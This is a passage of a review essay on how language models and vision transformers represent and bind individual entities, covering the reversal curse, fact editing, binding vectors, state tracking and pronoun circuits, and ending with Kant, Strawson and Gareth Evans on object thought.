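A simpler explanation is that a model trained to predict the next token learns the probability of "Mary Stone" given "Tom Smith's wife is", but not necessarily the reverse. If Tom's name never follows Mary's in the training text, the model doesn't have to learn the probability of "Tom Smith" given "Mary Stone". Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested this with GLM, which can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks using the text on both sides.

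*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) extended the comparison to BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, and to Gemma 3 4B. Gemma still predicted the next token, but each training text came after a copy of itself with blanks in it. The table gives results from both studies on reversed questions about invented celebrities.

| Model | Training task | Accuracy on reversed questions |
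|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | next token | 0% |
| GLM-2B | filling blanks | 88% |
| GLM-10B | next token | 0% |
| GLM-10B | filling blanks | 74% |
| BERT-Large | filling blanks | 86.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | next token, after a copy with blanks | 45.0% |
| BERT-Large and Gemma 3 4B | as above, but the name is never blank | 0% |

In the experiment in the last row, Coda-Forno and colleagues left blanks only outside the celebrity's name, so the model never had to predict the name, and reversal failed completely. The model therefore has to practise predicting the entity that the reversed question asks for, and seeing the text on both sides of a blank is not enough.

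Even then, training on blanks may not connect the two directions. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the activations from which the models predicted the missing entity in a fact and in its reverse. These activations were far apart, much like those for unrelated facts. A linear classifier was also poor at telling whether a difference vector came from a fact and its reverse or from that fact and another one. They conclude that training on blanks stores the two directions as separate entries.

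That conclusion is plausible but not certain. The two activations lead to different answers, so they must be some distance apart. The classifier is also best at detecting an offset that is roughly the same for every fact. If one matrix rotated each fact's activation into that of its reverse, each representation could be translated into the other, but the difference vectors could point in all directions and the classifier could miss the pattern. It would be better to fit a matrix on some facts and test it on others.

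### Why an increase in one direction does not carry over

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, locate the problem in the weights. In their simplest model, the score for entity $y$ after entity $x$ is

$$l(y \mid x) = x^\top \Theta\, y$$

where $\Theta$ is a matrix of weights. If each entity's vector has a single 1 and otherwise zeros, the score for "Mary" after "Tom" is one entry of $\Theta$, and the score for "Tom" after "Mary" is another. Training on the forward fact may raise the first from 0 to 5 and leave the second at 0. Zhu and colleagues prove that nearly the same thing happens with random vectors in a space of many dimensions, even if the model trains on both directions of every other pair. A loss that treated both directions alike would have its own problem, since it would also teach the model "tall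 is John" from "John is tall".

This proof does not rely on names with several tokens, so it seems to conflict with Wang and Sun's success in the version without names. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, suggest how both results could be right. They analyse a one-layer transformer in which gradient descent tends towards the weight matrix with the smallest *nuclear norm* (the sum of its singular values). This norm is low for matrices with repeated structure, so how the model handles the reverse direction depends on what else it has to learn.

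A simplified example with one couple shows the idea. The rows stand for Alice and Bob as inputs, the columns for Alice and Bob as outputs, and $x$ is the weight from Bob to Alice:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ x & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ x & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the left, the model has to learn only that Alice leads to Bob. For positive $x$ the nuclear norm is $1 + x$, so the norm is lowest at $x = 0$, and the model does not learn the reverse. On the right, the model also has to learn that Alice leads to Alice and Bob to Bob. The norm is then about 2.24 at $x = 0$ but 2 at $x = 1$, so learning the reverse makes the matrix simpler. Weight decay, a standard training technique that shrinks weights, has a similar effect. Wang and Sun also used it, which may help explain their result.

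Ma and colleagues tested the idea on a one-billion-parameter language model, using facts about 100 invented couples. Besides the forward facts, the model trained on sentences such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", which don't identify her husband. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from about zero to about 50%. The plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work. When the names were single-token numbers, accuracy was nearly 100%, but with three-token names it was 10%.

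### What would separate the explanations

The effect of name length supports Wang and Sun's account, because the training objective was the same for all names. However, numbers are unusual names and may differ in ways other than length. The experiment that never left the name blank supports the explanation based on the training objective. But training a model to predict a name is not enough. Chaudhry and colleagues trained their model to produce the celebrities' names at random, so every name was a prediction target, yet the model still could not reverse the facts without written reasoning.

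Wang and Sun's remedy does not show which explanation is right, because predicting concepts instead of tokens changes both the representations and the objective. Their version without names is also limited, because the models had practice at predicting almost all of the test entities. Each entity took part in six relations, in a random direction each time, so only about one in 64 was never the answer to a training question.

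Two experiments would be more decisive. The first would repeat the version without names, but no entity needed as an answer in the test would be an answer in a training fact. These entities could still appear as random outputs, so that the model does not simply learn to avoid them. If having a single vector per concept is what matters, reversal should still work. The second would keep ordinary next-token prediction on names and add a penalty on the distance between the model's representations of an entity when reading it and when predicting it. If this produced reversal without any reversed examples in training, the missing link between the two representations would be the main cause of the failure, but if accuracy stayed at zero, the objective would be the better explanation.

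### Editing one fact and checking the rest

Editing a fact about an entity tests whether a model integrates the change with other facts it has already learned about that entity. If an edit makes a model output that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also output that Jack is the brother of Lily-Rose Depp, Johnny Depp's daughter. Cohen and colleagues called such consequences *ripple effects* in 2024 and built a benchmark of 5,000 edits to measure them. The benchmark tests facts that follow logically from the edit, facts that take a further step to reach, and questions that use another name for the entity. It also tests whether unrelated facts have stayed the same.

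The editing methods they tested often failed to produce consistent changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than altering the weights, as it does with reversal. The standard account of recall suggests that the edits fail because of where they act. Many act on MLPs in the early or middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, here "Jack Depp". A question about Lily-Rose's brothers doesn't contain that name, so the altered weights may have no effect on it. Wang and Sun cite another group's finding that edits to a fact don't carry over to its reverse either.

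The edits themselves may be less reliable than reported. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang et al., 2025) points out that many evaluations give the model the earlier tokens of the correct answer while it is producing that answer. When models had to write the whole answer on their own, fewer than 40% of edits succeeded, compared with more than 95% in earlier evaluations. A missing ripple effect is therefore informative only if the model reliably gives the edited fact itself.

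### Combining hints from different documents

Models can also combine facts about an entity from separate texts. In 2024, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on documents that gave only the distances between a code-named city and known cities. No single distance identifies the city, but the models could state that it was Paris and answer other questions about it without writing out their reasoning. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models.

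This result is compatible with the reversal curse, even though identifying a city from distances seems harder than reversing a marriage, because every document contained the same code name. In the notation of the entanglement formula, $\alpha$ was nearly the same each time, so all the updates acted on the same representation and could gradually turn it into one that behaves like Paris. The new questions also contained the code name, so the model could use this representation to answer them, whereas a reversed question doesn't contain the name that served as the cue in training. A further experiment could give half of the distances under one code name and half under another, and state once that both names belong to the same city. If the model needed both halves to identify Paris, success would require it to integrate information across names.

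Models do worse when they have to chain facts about different entities. Zhu and colleagues prove that learning "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" separately does not enable a one-layer transformer to go directly from A to C. Chaudhry and colleagues tested a similar inference on Gemini 2.5 Flash with invented categories, much like learning that dogs are mammals and that mammals are warm-blooded, then concluding that dogs are warm-blooded. After training in written reasoning, the model did about as well as it did with all the facts in the prompt. It could recall one fact, write it down and continue from there, so this result does not require a link inside the network.

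### Does gradient descent produce fractured representations?

Kumar and colleagues suggest a general reason for such failures. In their view, training by gradient descent tends to produce representations that are not only fractured but also entangled, meaning that they mix concepts that should be independent. (Wang and Sun use "entanglement" more narrowly, for interference during learning, and regard shared structure as often beneficial once learning is over.)

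Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from two networks that draw the same skull, one evolved and one trained by gradient descent. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink, so the network had separate controls for meaningful parts. Similar changes in the network trained by gradient descent distorted several parts of the picture at once.

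There are good reasons not to apply this result directly to language models. Each of these networks learned a single picture, and nothing in its training rewarded being able to move the mouth independently of the eyes. A language model is trained on many different sentences about the same person or city and has limited room to store each occurrence separately. The evolved skull also came from an unusual process, in which people selected pictures they found interesting over many generations. Kumar and colleagues give suggestive examples of inconsistent behaviour in large language models, but no comparable measurements of their internal representations.

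Wang and Sun's experiment without names is evidence against the strong claim that gradient descent inevitably produces fracture. Its transformers, trained this way, learned a rule of inversion that applied to new entities, and they generally did better when they had more entities to learn from. Fracture seems to depend on how entities enter the network and on whether the training data rewards reuse. Both conditions are poor for facts about people whose names span several tokens, when each fact appears in only a few documents and usually in the same order.

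## How does a model keep track of one individual within a single text or image?

After reading "Ann loves pie, Tim loves cod", a language model should answer "cod" when asked what Tim loves. It cannot have learned this in training, because Ann and Tim may exist only in this text. Activations that represent "Ann", "Tim", "pie" and "cod" are not enough, since they could be nearly the same for "Ann loves cod, Tim loves pie". The model's activations must also contain something that links each food to the right person, and an in-context pointer provides that link.

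### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They proposed that a model marks each person and the matching country with *binding vectors*. If $e$ is the $k$-th person in the text and $a$ the $k$-th country, their activations are

$$Z_E = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_A = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

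where $f_E(e)$ and $f_A(a)$ depend only on who the person is and which country it is, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ depend only on the pair. To find where Bob lives, the model looks for the country whose binding vector goes with his.

If the proposal is right, exchanging the binding vectors should exchange the answers. Suppose France has the activation $(1,0,0)$ and Thailand has $(0,1,2)$, where the last number is the marker for the pair. Adding 2 to France's marker and subtracting 2 from Thailand's gives $(1,0,2)$ and $(0,1,0)$. The activations still represent the same countries, but France now has Bob's marker, so the model should place Bob in Paris.

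Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two markers by averaging over 500 samples, then made this exchange in LLaMA-30B. The table shows how often the model still gave the answer that the text supports, corrected for its general preference for some answers.

| Exchanged binding vectors | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
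| Those of the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Those of the people | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |
| Any of these, using random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

A model picking at random between the two cities would score about 50%. Scores near zero mean the model consistently chose the other person's city. Exchanging both sets of vectors restored the original answers because each person again matched their country.

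Binding vectors seem to contain very little information about the people or the topic. Using texts with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the binding vectors with ones estimated from the same kind of text or from other kinds. Accuracy was 88% with vectors from the same kind of text, 80% with vectors from a task about fruit and 71% with vectors from one about coloured shapes. When they erased the vectors without replacing them, it was 30%, about chance. With vectors from short biographies, in which the attributes were several tokens long, accuracy was only 47%. The method worked better in larger models, but Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering format in which the model used a different mechanism.

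They also moved the activations of the two names past each other by altering the position information that attention uses, and the answers hardly changed. This seems to conflict with later work. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) summarises that work as finding that models number the groups in a text by order of mention. Both findings can be true if the model encodes the number in the name's activation when it first processes the name, because the number then moves with the activation.

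### Three ways to find the right clause

Order of mention works well as a pointer in texts with two or three clauses, but less well in longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on texts with up to 20 clauses like "Ann loves pie", and found that models combine three mechanisms.

The *positional mechanism* finds a clause by its place in the list. The *lexical mechanism* uses the name in the question, so "What does Ann love?" leads to the clause that contains "Ann". The *reflexive mechanism* uses a pointer to the answer word itself. The model needs it for questions such as "Who loves pie?" because attention only runs backwards. The activation at "Ann" cannot record that Ann loves pie, since "pie" comes later, so the model cannot find Ann by searching for a person marked with "pie". The activation at "pie", however,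 can hold a pointer back to "Ann".

In an ordinary text all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used interchange interventions on pairs of texts like these:

- Source: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"
- Base: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"

They copied the activation at the last token of the source into the same position in the base. The answer to the base question is "tea" without this patch, and each mechanism predicts a different answer with it.

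| Mechanism | Information in the patched activation | Answer in the base text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second clause | jam |
| Lexical | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise how the mechanisms combine with a formula for the score of the answer in clause $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

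Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the clauses that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select, which in the example are 2, 1 and 3. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each raise the score of a single clause. The positional mechanism also raises the scores of neighbouring clauses, following a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the full version, $\sigma$ and the lexical and reflexive weights vary with the clause. Suppose the positional mechanism contributes 1, 2, 1 and 0 to the four clauses, the lexical mechanism adds 3 to clause 1, and the reflexive mechanism adds 1 to clause 3. The totals are 4, 2, 2 and 0, so the model answers "ale".

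In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, the activation at the last token carries this information in layers 16 to 18. Near the beginning or end of a list of 20 clauses, the positional mechanism almost entirely determines the answer. In the middle, it accounts for only about 20% of answers, and many of the rest come from clauses near the one it points to. The other two mechanisms matter more there. The model relies mainly on the lexical mechanism when the answer is the last item in its clause, as in "What does Ann love?", and on the reflexive one when the answer is the first item, as in "Who loves pie?"

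In this design, a patch that contained a pointer to "pie" would have the same effect as one that contained the answer "pie" itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore replaced the answer in the source with a word that does not occur in the base text, such as "cod". The model did not answer "cod" when they patched the last layer before retrieval, but it did when they patched the next layer. At the earlier layer, the activation must have held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the base text.

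The combined formula predicted the model's average probabilities for the clauses with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The older view, in which the positional mechanism selects exactly one clause, scored 0.44, lower than giving every clause the same probability (about 0.5). This test is harsh on the older view because the measure heavily penalises putting all the probability on one clause. When the probabilities followed a bell curve instead, the positional mechanism alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84. The other two mechanisms therefore improve the prediction considerably, but by less than the gap between 0.44 and 0.95 suggests.

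When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the clauses, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, there was almost no positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the first clause. They suggest this could explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

The questions in these experiments repeat a word from the text exactly. The experiments therefore don't test whether the lexical mechanism would find Ann's clause if the question called her "Tim's sister". The model would then also have to link that description to her name.

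Models can keep information about more than one individual at a single token. *Slot Machines* reports that an activation most reliably represents the entity the text is currently describing and the one before it. Later layers make only limited use of information about the earlier entity, so a probe that finds both entities at one token does not show that the model can use both there.

### Does a model update an object's state as it reads?

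Individuals in a text also change. If a character puts a watch into a box and later takes it out, a reader might revise a mental picture of the box at each step. A model could do the same, or it could work out the box's contents from the sentences only when asked.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested this with texts about seven boxes. Each text lists the contents of the boxes, gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the". They trained two sets of linear probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at this final "the", one to predict which box each object was in and the other to predict only whether an object was in the box named in the final phrase.

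For objects mentioned in the text, the probes for all boxes were right less than 30% of the time (chance is about 12%), while the probes for the queried box were right nearly 90% of the time (chance is about 50%). The 90% figure is hard to judge because most objects are in other boxes, so a probe that always answered "no" might also do well. But the model needs information about the queried box's contents to answer correctly, so the low score for the other boxes is more informative.

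Tang and colleagues also looked for each box's contents at the latest instruction about that box, but could not read them from the activations there. They found no sign that the model works through the changes one by one across its layers, since a box's earlier contents were not easier to read in earlier layers. They conclude that the model collects the relevant information from the whole text in parallel once it reaches the question. All of this evidence comes from linear probes, which would miss a record of the boxes stored in a nonlinear form.

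*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) supports this conclusion with a different task, in which two objects each have one colour in reality and another in a painting. At the token for one object, probes could read that object's colours only slightly better than the other object's, and this difference disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. The paper infers that models re-read a binding from its source when a question requires it.

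*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) reports that more of the tracking happens before the question. In Gemma and Llama models, it identifies a small group of attention heads that passes on information about bindings and uses the updated binding when the question names the entity. These findings are compatible if the model marks each change where the text describes it but combines the marks into a complete state only when it needs an answer.

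### A removed object with no box

CodeLlama handles "Put the watch into Box 1" with much the same mechanism it uses for the original list, including pointers based on order of mention. For removals, Tang and colleagues found that the model instead attaches a "remove tag" to the object's word, which makes the model less likely to name that object later. When they erased this tag at "jar" in an early layer, the model listed the jar again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect on the jar. The tag the model uses therefore marks the jar as removed without specifying from which box.

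In the original texts, no two boxes contained the same kind of object, so this shortcut always gave the right answer. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 new texts for each of three situations in which the shortcut would fail. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, and the text says to remove it from Box 0 | 84% | 49% |
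| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach from Box 1, then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

The instruction about the hat is strange because Box 0 contains no hat, so it might be reasonable to treat "Box 0" as a mistake for Box 3. The pills are a clearer case because the text describes two individuals with the same name, and what happens to one changes the model's answer about the other. Erasing the tag in the most effective layer restored the missing object in 73% to 74% of these failures, which is good evidence that the tag causes most of them.

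The larger model made fewer mistakes in every situation and hardly any with the peach, so the newest models may no longer make some of these errors. For CodeLlama, however, the results are evidence against an internal list of objects that the model revises as it reads, because such a list would have separate entries for the two pills.

### Pronouns and groups

Texts usually use pronouns to avoid repeating a name every time. In "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", the word "he" refers to John, and the next word could be "her" for one woman or "them" for both. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) studied how small models, mainly Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, choose between these pronouns. It compared this sentence with one in which Mary has a bike instead of a sister. People do not usually wave at bikes, so "them" is much less suitable in that version.

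They copied the outputs of single attention heads from the bike sentence into the sister sentence and measured how far the probability of "them" fell. Three groups of heads mattered:

- *Pronoun interpretation heads* link pronouns to earlier mentions. In the example, "her" attends to "Mary" and "he" attends to "John".
- *Plurality formation heads* find the people who could form a group. At the last word, the strongest of these heads attends to all of "Mary and her sister" but stops at "her" in "Mary and her bike".
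- *Pronoun selection heads*, in layer 23, attend to the individuals that the next pronoun will refer to and directly affect which pronoun the model predicts.

When "with" replaces "and", the strongest plurality formation head gives almost no attention to the second person mentioned, and the models are less likely to predict a plural pronoun. Experiments have found the same preference in human readers. Dang and colleagues found similar heads in a smaller Qwen3 model and in GPT2-medium.

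These results show how a model can link a pronoun to several individuals at once, but not whether it then represents the group as a separate entity. The selection heads attend to Mary and to the sister, which they could do without a single representation of the pair. A stronger test would continue the text with something the two women did together, then check whether swapping the group's activations also moves that fact. Dang and colleagues also studied only pairs joined in one phrase. In "John met Mary at the station, and they took a taxi", a model would have to combine John and Mary from separate places in the sentence.

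### Which parts of an image belong together

A similar problem arises in vision transformers, which cut an image into a grid of square patches and compute an activation for each. A photograph of two identical cars has many pairs of patches that look the same but belong to different cars.

Li and colleagues examined whether the activations show which patches belong together. In Li, Salehi and colleagues' *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025), a probe takes the activations $x$ and $y$ of two patches and estimates the probability that both are part of the same object:

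$$p(\text{same object}) = \sigma\left(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\, y + b\right)$$

The probe multiplies the two activations because adding them is not enough. Suppose each patch has a single number, $+1$ for one car and $-1$ for the other. The product is $1$ for two patches of the same car and $-1$ otherwise. The sum is $2$ or $-2$ for patches of the same car and $0$ for patches of different cars, so no single threshold can separate the two cases. Attention also compares pairs of tokens by multiplication, so a transformer could use this kind of signal directly.

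Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so always answering "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The probe's best accuracy was 90.2% for DINOv2-Large, which is trained to produce consistent representations of different views of an image. It was 84.2% for a model trained on labelled images, 82.9% for CLIP, and 76.3% for MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches. All four are vision transformers, so the architecture does not produce the signal without training that favours it.

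In one test image with a red boat and several red cars, some of them identical, DINOv2 distinguished the individual cars most strongly in its middle layers. Later layers gave more weight to category and increasingly treated patches of all the cars as belonging together.

To test whether the model depends on the signal, Li and colleagues randomly swapped the relevant part of the activations between patches at layer 18. They then measured how well a separate network, retrained for each condition, could outline objects. The score is the area where the predicted and true outlines overlap, divided by the total area they cover.

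| Patches with exchanged signals | Outlining kinds of object | Outlining individual objects | Error on the original training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 35.1% | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.0% | 31.4% | 0.659 |
| All | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.675 |

The loss was larger for individual objects, as expected if the signal distinguishes individuals. Replacing each patch's signal with the average for its true object raised the score for individual objects to 37.0%, but some improvement is unsurprising because the replacement supplies information from the correct outlines. The random exchange may also have damaged the activations in ways unrelated to binding, and an equally large disturbance in other directions would be a useful control. Li and colleagues state that they have not established a causal link to performance on such tasks.

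### Does the entity's own representation change during a text?

In Feng and Steinhardt's formula, the binding vector varies while $f_E(e)$, the part that represents the person, stays the same. Over a long text, $f_E(e)$ might change too. If Paris gets a new mayor and its centre floods during a story, the activations at the first and hundredth mentions of "Paris" might differ by more than the binding vector.

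Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured how activations change as a text gets longer. In one task, they placed 36 words such as "apple", "bird" and "car" at random on a six-by-six grid. The model read the words along a random walk through the grid and had to infer which words were neighbours. If $x_k$ is the activation at the $k$-th word in some layer, the step to the next word is $v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$, and the curvature is the angle between successive steps:

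$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}\right)$$

As the text grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, Gemma 2 27B became better at predicting neighbours, and the path through its activations became straighter. The straightening was strongest in layers 15 to 25. On ordinary text, the path was also straightest in these layers and became less straight in the final ones. In tasks where the model had to infer a rule from examples, such as giving a country's capital, the path through the answers did not become straighter with more examples.

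The context therefore reshapes activations mostly in the middle layers, at least in some tasks. But curvature is measured over a sequence of words, and the path can become straighter even if the part of each word's activation that represents the entity stays the same. Suppose the entity parts of three successive words are $(0,1)$, $(0,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, and the context adds $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$. The steps between words are then $(1,-2)$ and $(1,2)$, and the angle between them is about 127°. If a longer context adds $(0,0)$, $(4,0)$ and $(8,0)$ instead, the angle falls to about 53°, although the entity parts have not changed. An experimenter could test whether they change in a real model by comparing the activations for "apple" in many grids after subtracting the average for each context. Hosseini and colleagues also report only correlations, from a single family of models.

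Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, show that what a direction indicates can reverse within one conversation. They fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the score of answer $a$ to question $q$ along this direction, the margin is the sum over questions of

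$$\phi(q, a^{+}) - \phi(q, a^{-})$$

where $a^{+}$ is the factually correct answer and $a^{-}$ the incorrect one.

They then fed the model a conversation in which an AI system discusses its own consciousness. The margin for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" was positive at the start, meaning that the model represented the denial as the true answer, but negative by the end. The same happened with a conversation in which an AI system makes claims about chakras and describes itself as a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same.

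A constant shift cannot explain the reversal. If the conversation added the same amount to every score, that amount would cancel in the difference $\phi(q,a^{+}) - \phi(q,a^{-})$. The model's answers also changed, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

These results concern a direction for truth rather than a vector for an entity. But many of the affected questions are about one entity, the model itself, so the results show that a text can change which attributes the model represents an entity as having. The change does not seem to replace what the model learned in training. When the text was an argument between two AI systems about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories with similar claims had a much weaker effect. Lampinen and colleagues take this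 as a sign that the model is playing a role suggested by the conversation. They also found that steering along a direction can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so a probe or steering vector for an entity's attributes may need testing late in a text as well as at the beginning.

### How pointers work with stored knowledge

In Feng and Steinhardt's task, the text gives Bob's country, Thailand, but does not mention Bangkok. The model has to use the binding vector to link Bob to Thailand, then recall the capital from its weights. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the binding vectors, the model named the capital of the other person's country. A binding vector can therefore change without affecting what the model knows about the country it marks.

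Pointers also help explain why the reversal curse mostly does not affect facts in the prompt. If the prompt contains "Ann loves pie", a model can answer "Who loves pie?" by using the pointer from "pie" back to "Ann". No such pointer exists for a sentence that the model read only in training.

It is less clear whether a description can lead to a pointer through stored knowledge. Suppose a text places Marie Curie in the garden and Napoleon in the kitchen, followed by the question "Where is the discoverer of radium?" The lexical mechanism can find the right clause only if the description leads to something that matches the name. In Gemma 2 2B, the information for choosing a clause reaches the last token in layers 16 to 18 of 26, so the earlier layers may be enough to identify Curie. An experimenter could test this by exchanging the binding vectors of the two names. If the model then answered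 "kitchen" for both "Marie Curie" and "the discoverer of radium", the description would have led to the same pointer as the name. If only the answer for the name changed, the model would be handling the description another way.

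## Why have philosophers held that a concept of an object must be integrated with other concepts?

The experiments on language models start from the assumption that some internal states represent Paris, then look for links between those states. Philosophers have asked the more basic question of what a thinker must be able to do before any of its states counts as a thought about Paris. Many of them have concluded that no thinker could have a single, isolated thought about an object. Their reasons differ, and support different kinds of integration.

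### Kant on combining representations

Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) distinguishes two kinds of representation. An *intuition* represents one particular object, or a particular attribute of it at a particular time. Richard Evans (2022), in *The Apperception Engine*, which turns Kant's theory into a design for a computer program, gives the example of a certain jumper and its dirtiness. A *concept* is general, and many intuitions can fall under it. The senses supply intuitions, but Kant denies that a mere series of them amounts to experience of a jumper. His argument goes roughly as follows:

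1. The senses supply many separate representations, but not their combination.
2. A representation is nothing to a subject who could never recognise it as her own.
3. She can recognise several representations as her own only if she can bring them together in one consciousness.
4. To experience an object, and not just a succession of her own states, she must combine them by a rule for what belongs together. Concepts are such rules.
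5. Experience of an object therefore requires combining representations under concepts in one consciousness.

Kant illustrates the need for rules with a house and a ship. Someone who looks over a house may see the roof before or after the ground floor, although both exist at the same time. Someone who watches a ship drift downstream must see it upstream first. The perceptions come one after another in both cases, so their succession alone doesn't determine whether the object has changed. The viewer needs concepts, including cause and effect, to experience the house as staying the same and the ship as moving.

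Kant wants to explain how a subject can represent an object at all, whether correctly or not. As Richard Evans emphasises, this is not a theory of knowledge. The weakest point in the argument is probably the step from one consciousness to objects, since a subject might have a unified series of flashes and tones without taking them to be experiences of anything. Peter Strawson, who defended a version of the argument in 1966, replied that such a subject could not distinguish her experiences from what they are experiences of, and so would have no use for the idea that they are hers. This is a good reply for creatures that think about their own experiences, but it leaves open whether simpler animals can perceive objects without doing so.

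### Strawson on finding the same thing again

Strawson wanted to keep Kant's conclusions without his theory of mental processes, though Richard Evans objects that little in Kant is intelligible without it. In *Individuals* (1959), Strawson starts from how a thinker singles out one particular thing. A description, however detailed, is not enough, because something in a distant part of the universe might fit it equally well. The thinker can rule this out by relating the thing to something she can point to now. To think about things out of sight, she therefore needs a single framework of places and times that includes her own position and relates each thing to every other.

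Strawson then argues that nobody could have such a framework without reidentifying things:

1. Thinkers have a single spatio-temporal framework for particular things.
2. Nobody observes the world without interruption, because people sleep and turn away.
3. If a thinker never accepted that something she saw after an interruption was the same as something she saw before it, she would have a new and unconnected framework for each period of observation.
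4. Having a single framework therefore requires accepting, at least sometimes, that a thing is the same one again.

Suppose a woman returns from lunch and wonders whether someone has replaced her desk lamp. Her doubt makes sense only if she takes the room to be the one she left, since otherwise there is no single place where one lamp could have replaced another. Barry Stroud objected in 1968 that arguments of this kind show what people must believe, not that the belief is true. His objection is serious if the aim is to refute scepticism about whether objects persist, but it doesn't affect the claim about how people must think about objects.

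Strawson also considered whether the framework has to be spatial. He imagined a world of only sounds, with a continuous background sound whose pitch gradually rises and falls. A listener could treat each pitch of the background sound as a place, and believe that a melody she no longer hears continues at another place. Something that works like space might therefore be enough.

Research on perception supports the priority Strawson gives to place and time. In *Mental Files*, Murez and Recanati (2016) describe the *tunnel effect*, in which a yellow ball disappears behind a screen and a red cup emerges when the ball should have. Adults see a single object that has changed. In another experiment, ten-month-old infants saw a red ball appear on one side of a screen and a blue ball on the other. They expected only one object behind the screen, although other tests show that they notice the change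 of colour. Following an object through space seems to come before using its properties to identify it.

### The Generality Constraint

Gareth Evans added a requirement on how thoughts about objects combine. Grzankowski (2022), in *Generalized generality and non-propositional attitudes*, gives the example of someone who can think that Sally is tall and that Mary is short. According to Evans's Generality Constraint (1982), this person must also be able to think that Sally is short and that Mary is tall. In general, if $Fa$ stands for the thought that $a$ is $F$,

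$$\text{can think } Fa \text{ and } Gb \;\Rightarrow\; \text{can think } Ga \text{ and } Fb$$

The constraint applies to thinkers under ideal conditions, so a blow to the head that prevents someone from thinking one of these thoughts is not a counterexample. It also doesn't imply that a thinker can have infinitely many thoughts.

Some representations do not combine in this way. To work out where a sound comes from, the brain has to represent the speed of sound and the distance between the ears. As Evans points out, it need not be able to represent the speed of light or the distance between any two other things. Grzankowski adds an example with three patches of colour, X, Y and Z. A viewer can see that X and Y match, but Z is too far away for her to see it clearly at the same time as X. She can see each patch, and she can see sameness of colour, but she cannot see that Z and X have the same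 colour, although she can easily think that they do.

Evans bases the constraint mainly on the claim that thinking uses separable abilities. The thought that Sally is tall and the thought that Mary is tall both use an ability to think of things as tall. If the ability is the same in both thoughts, it cannot depend on Sally or on Mary, so the thinker should be able to use it with any other object she can think about. This is a good argument against the view that each whole thought uses a different ability. It is less convincing as an argument that the thinker can form every combination, because an ability may have limits, just as someone who can lift many boxes may not be able to lift every box.

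A further ground comes from what Evans called Russell's Principle, that to think about an object one must know which object it is. Suppose someone once saw two indistinguishable steel balls rotate around the same point and now believes nothing about one that he does not also believe about the other. Evans found it plausible that this person cannot think about just one of them. Grush, in *Understanding Evans*, explains that Evans went on to argue that a causal connection between a belief and an object is not enough to make the belief about that object. (Tyler Burge has criticised this argument, in Grush's view because he misunderstood it.)

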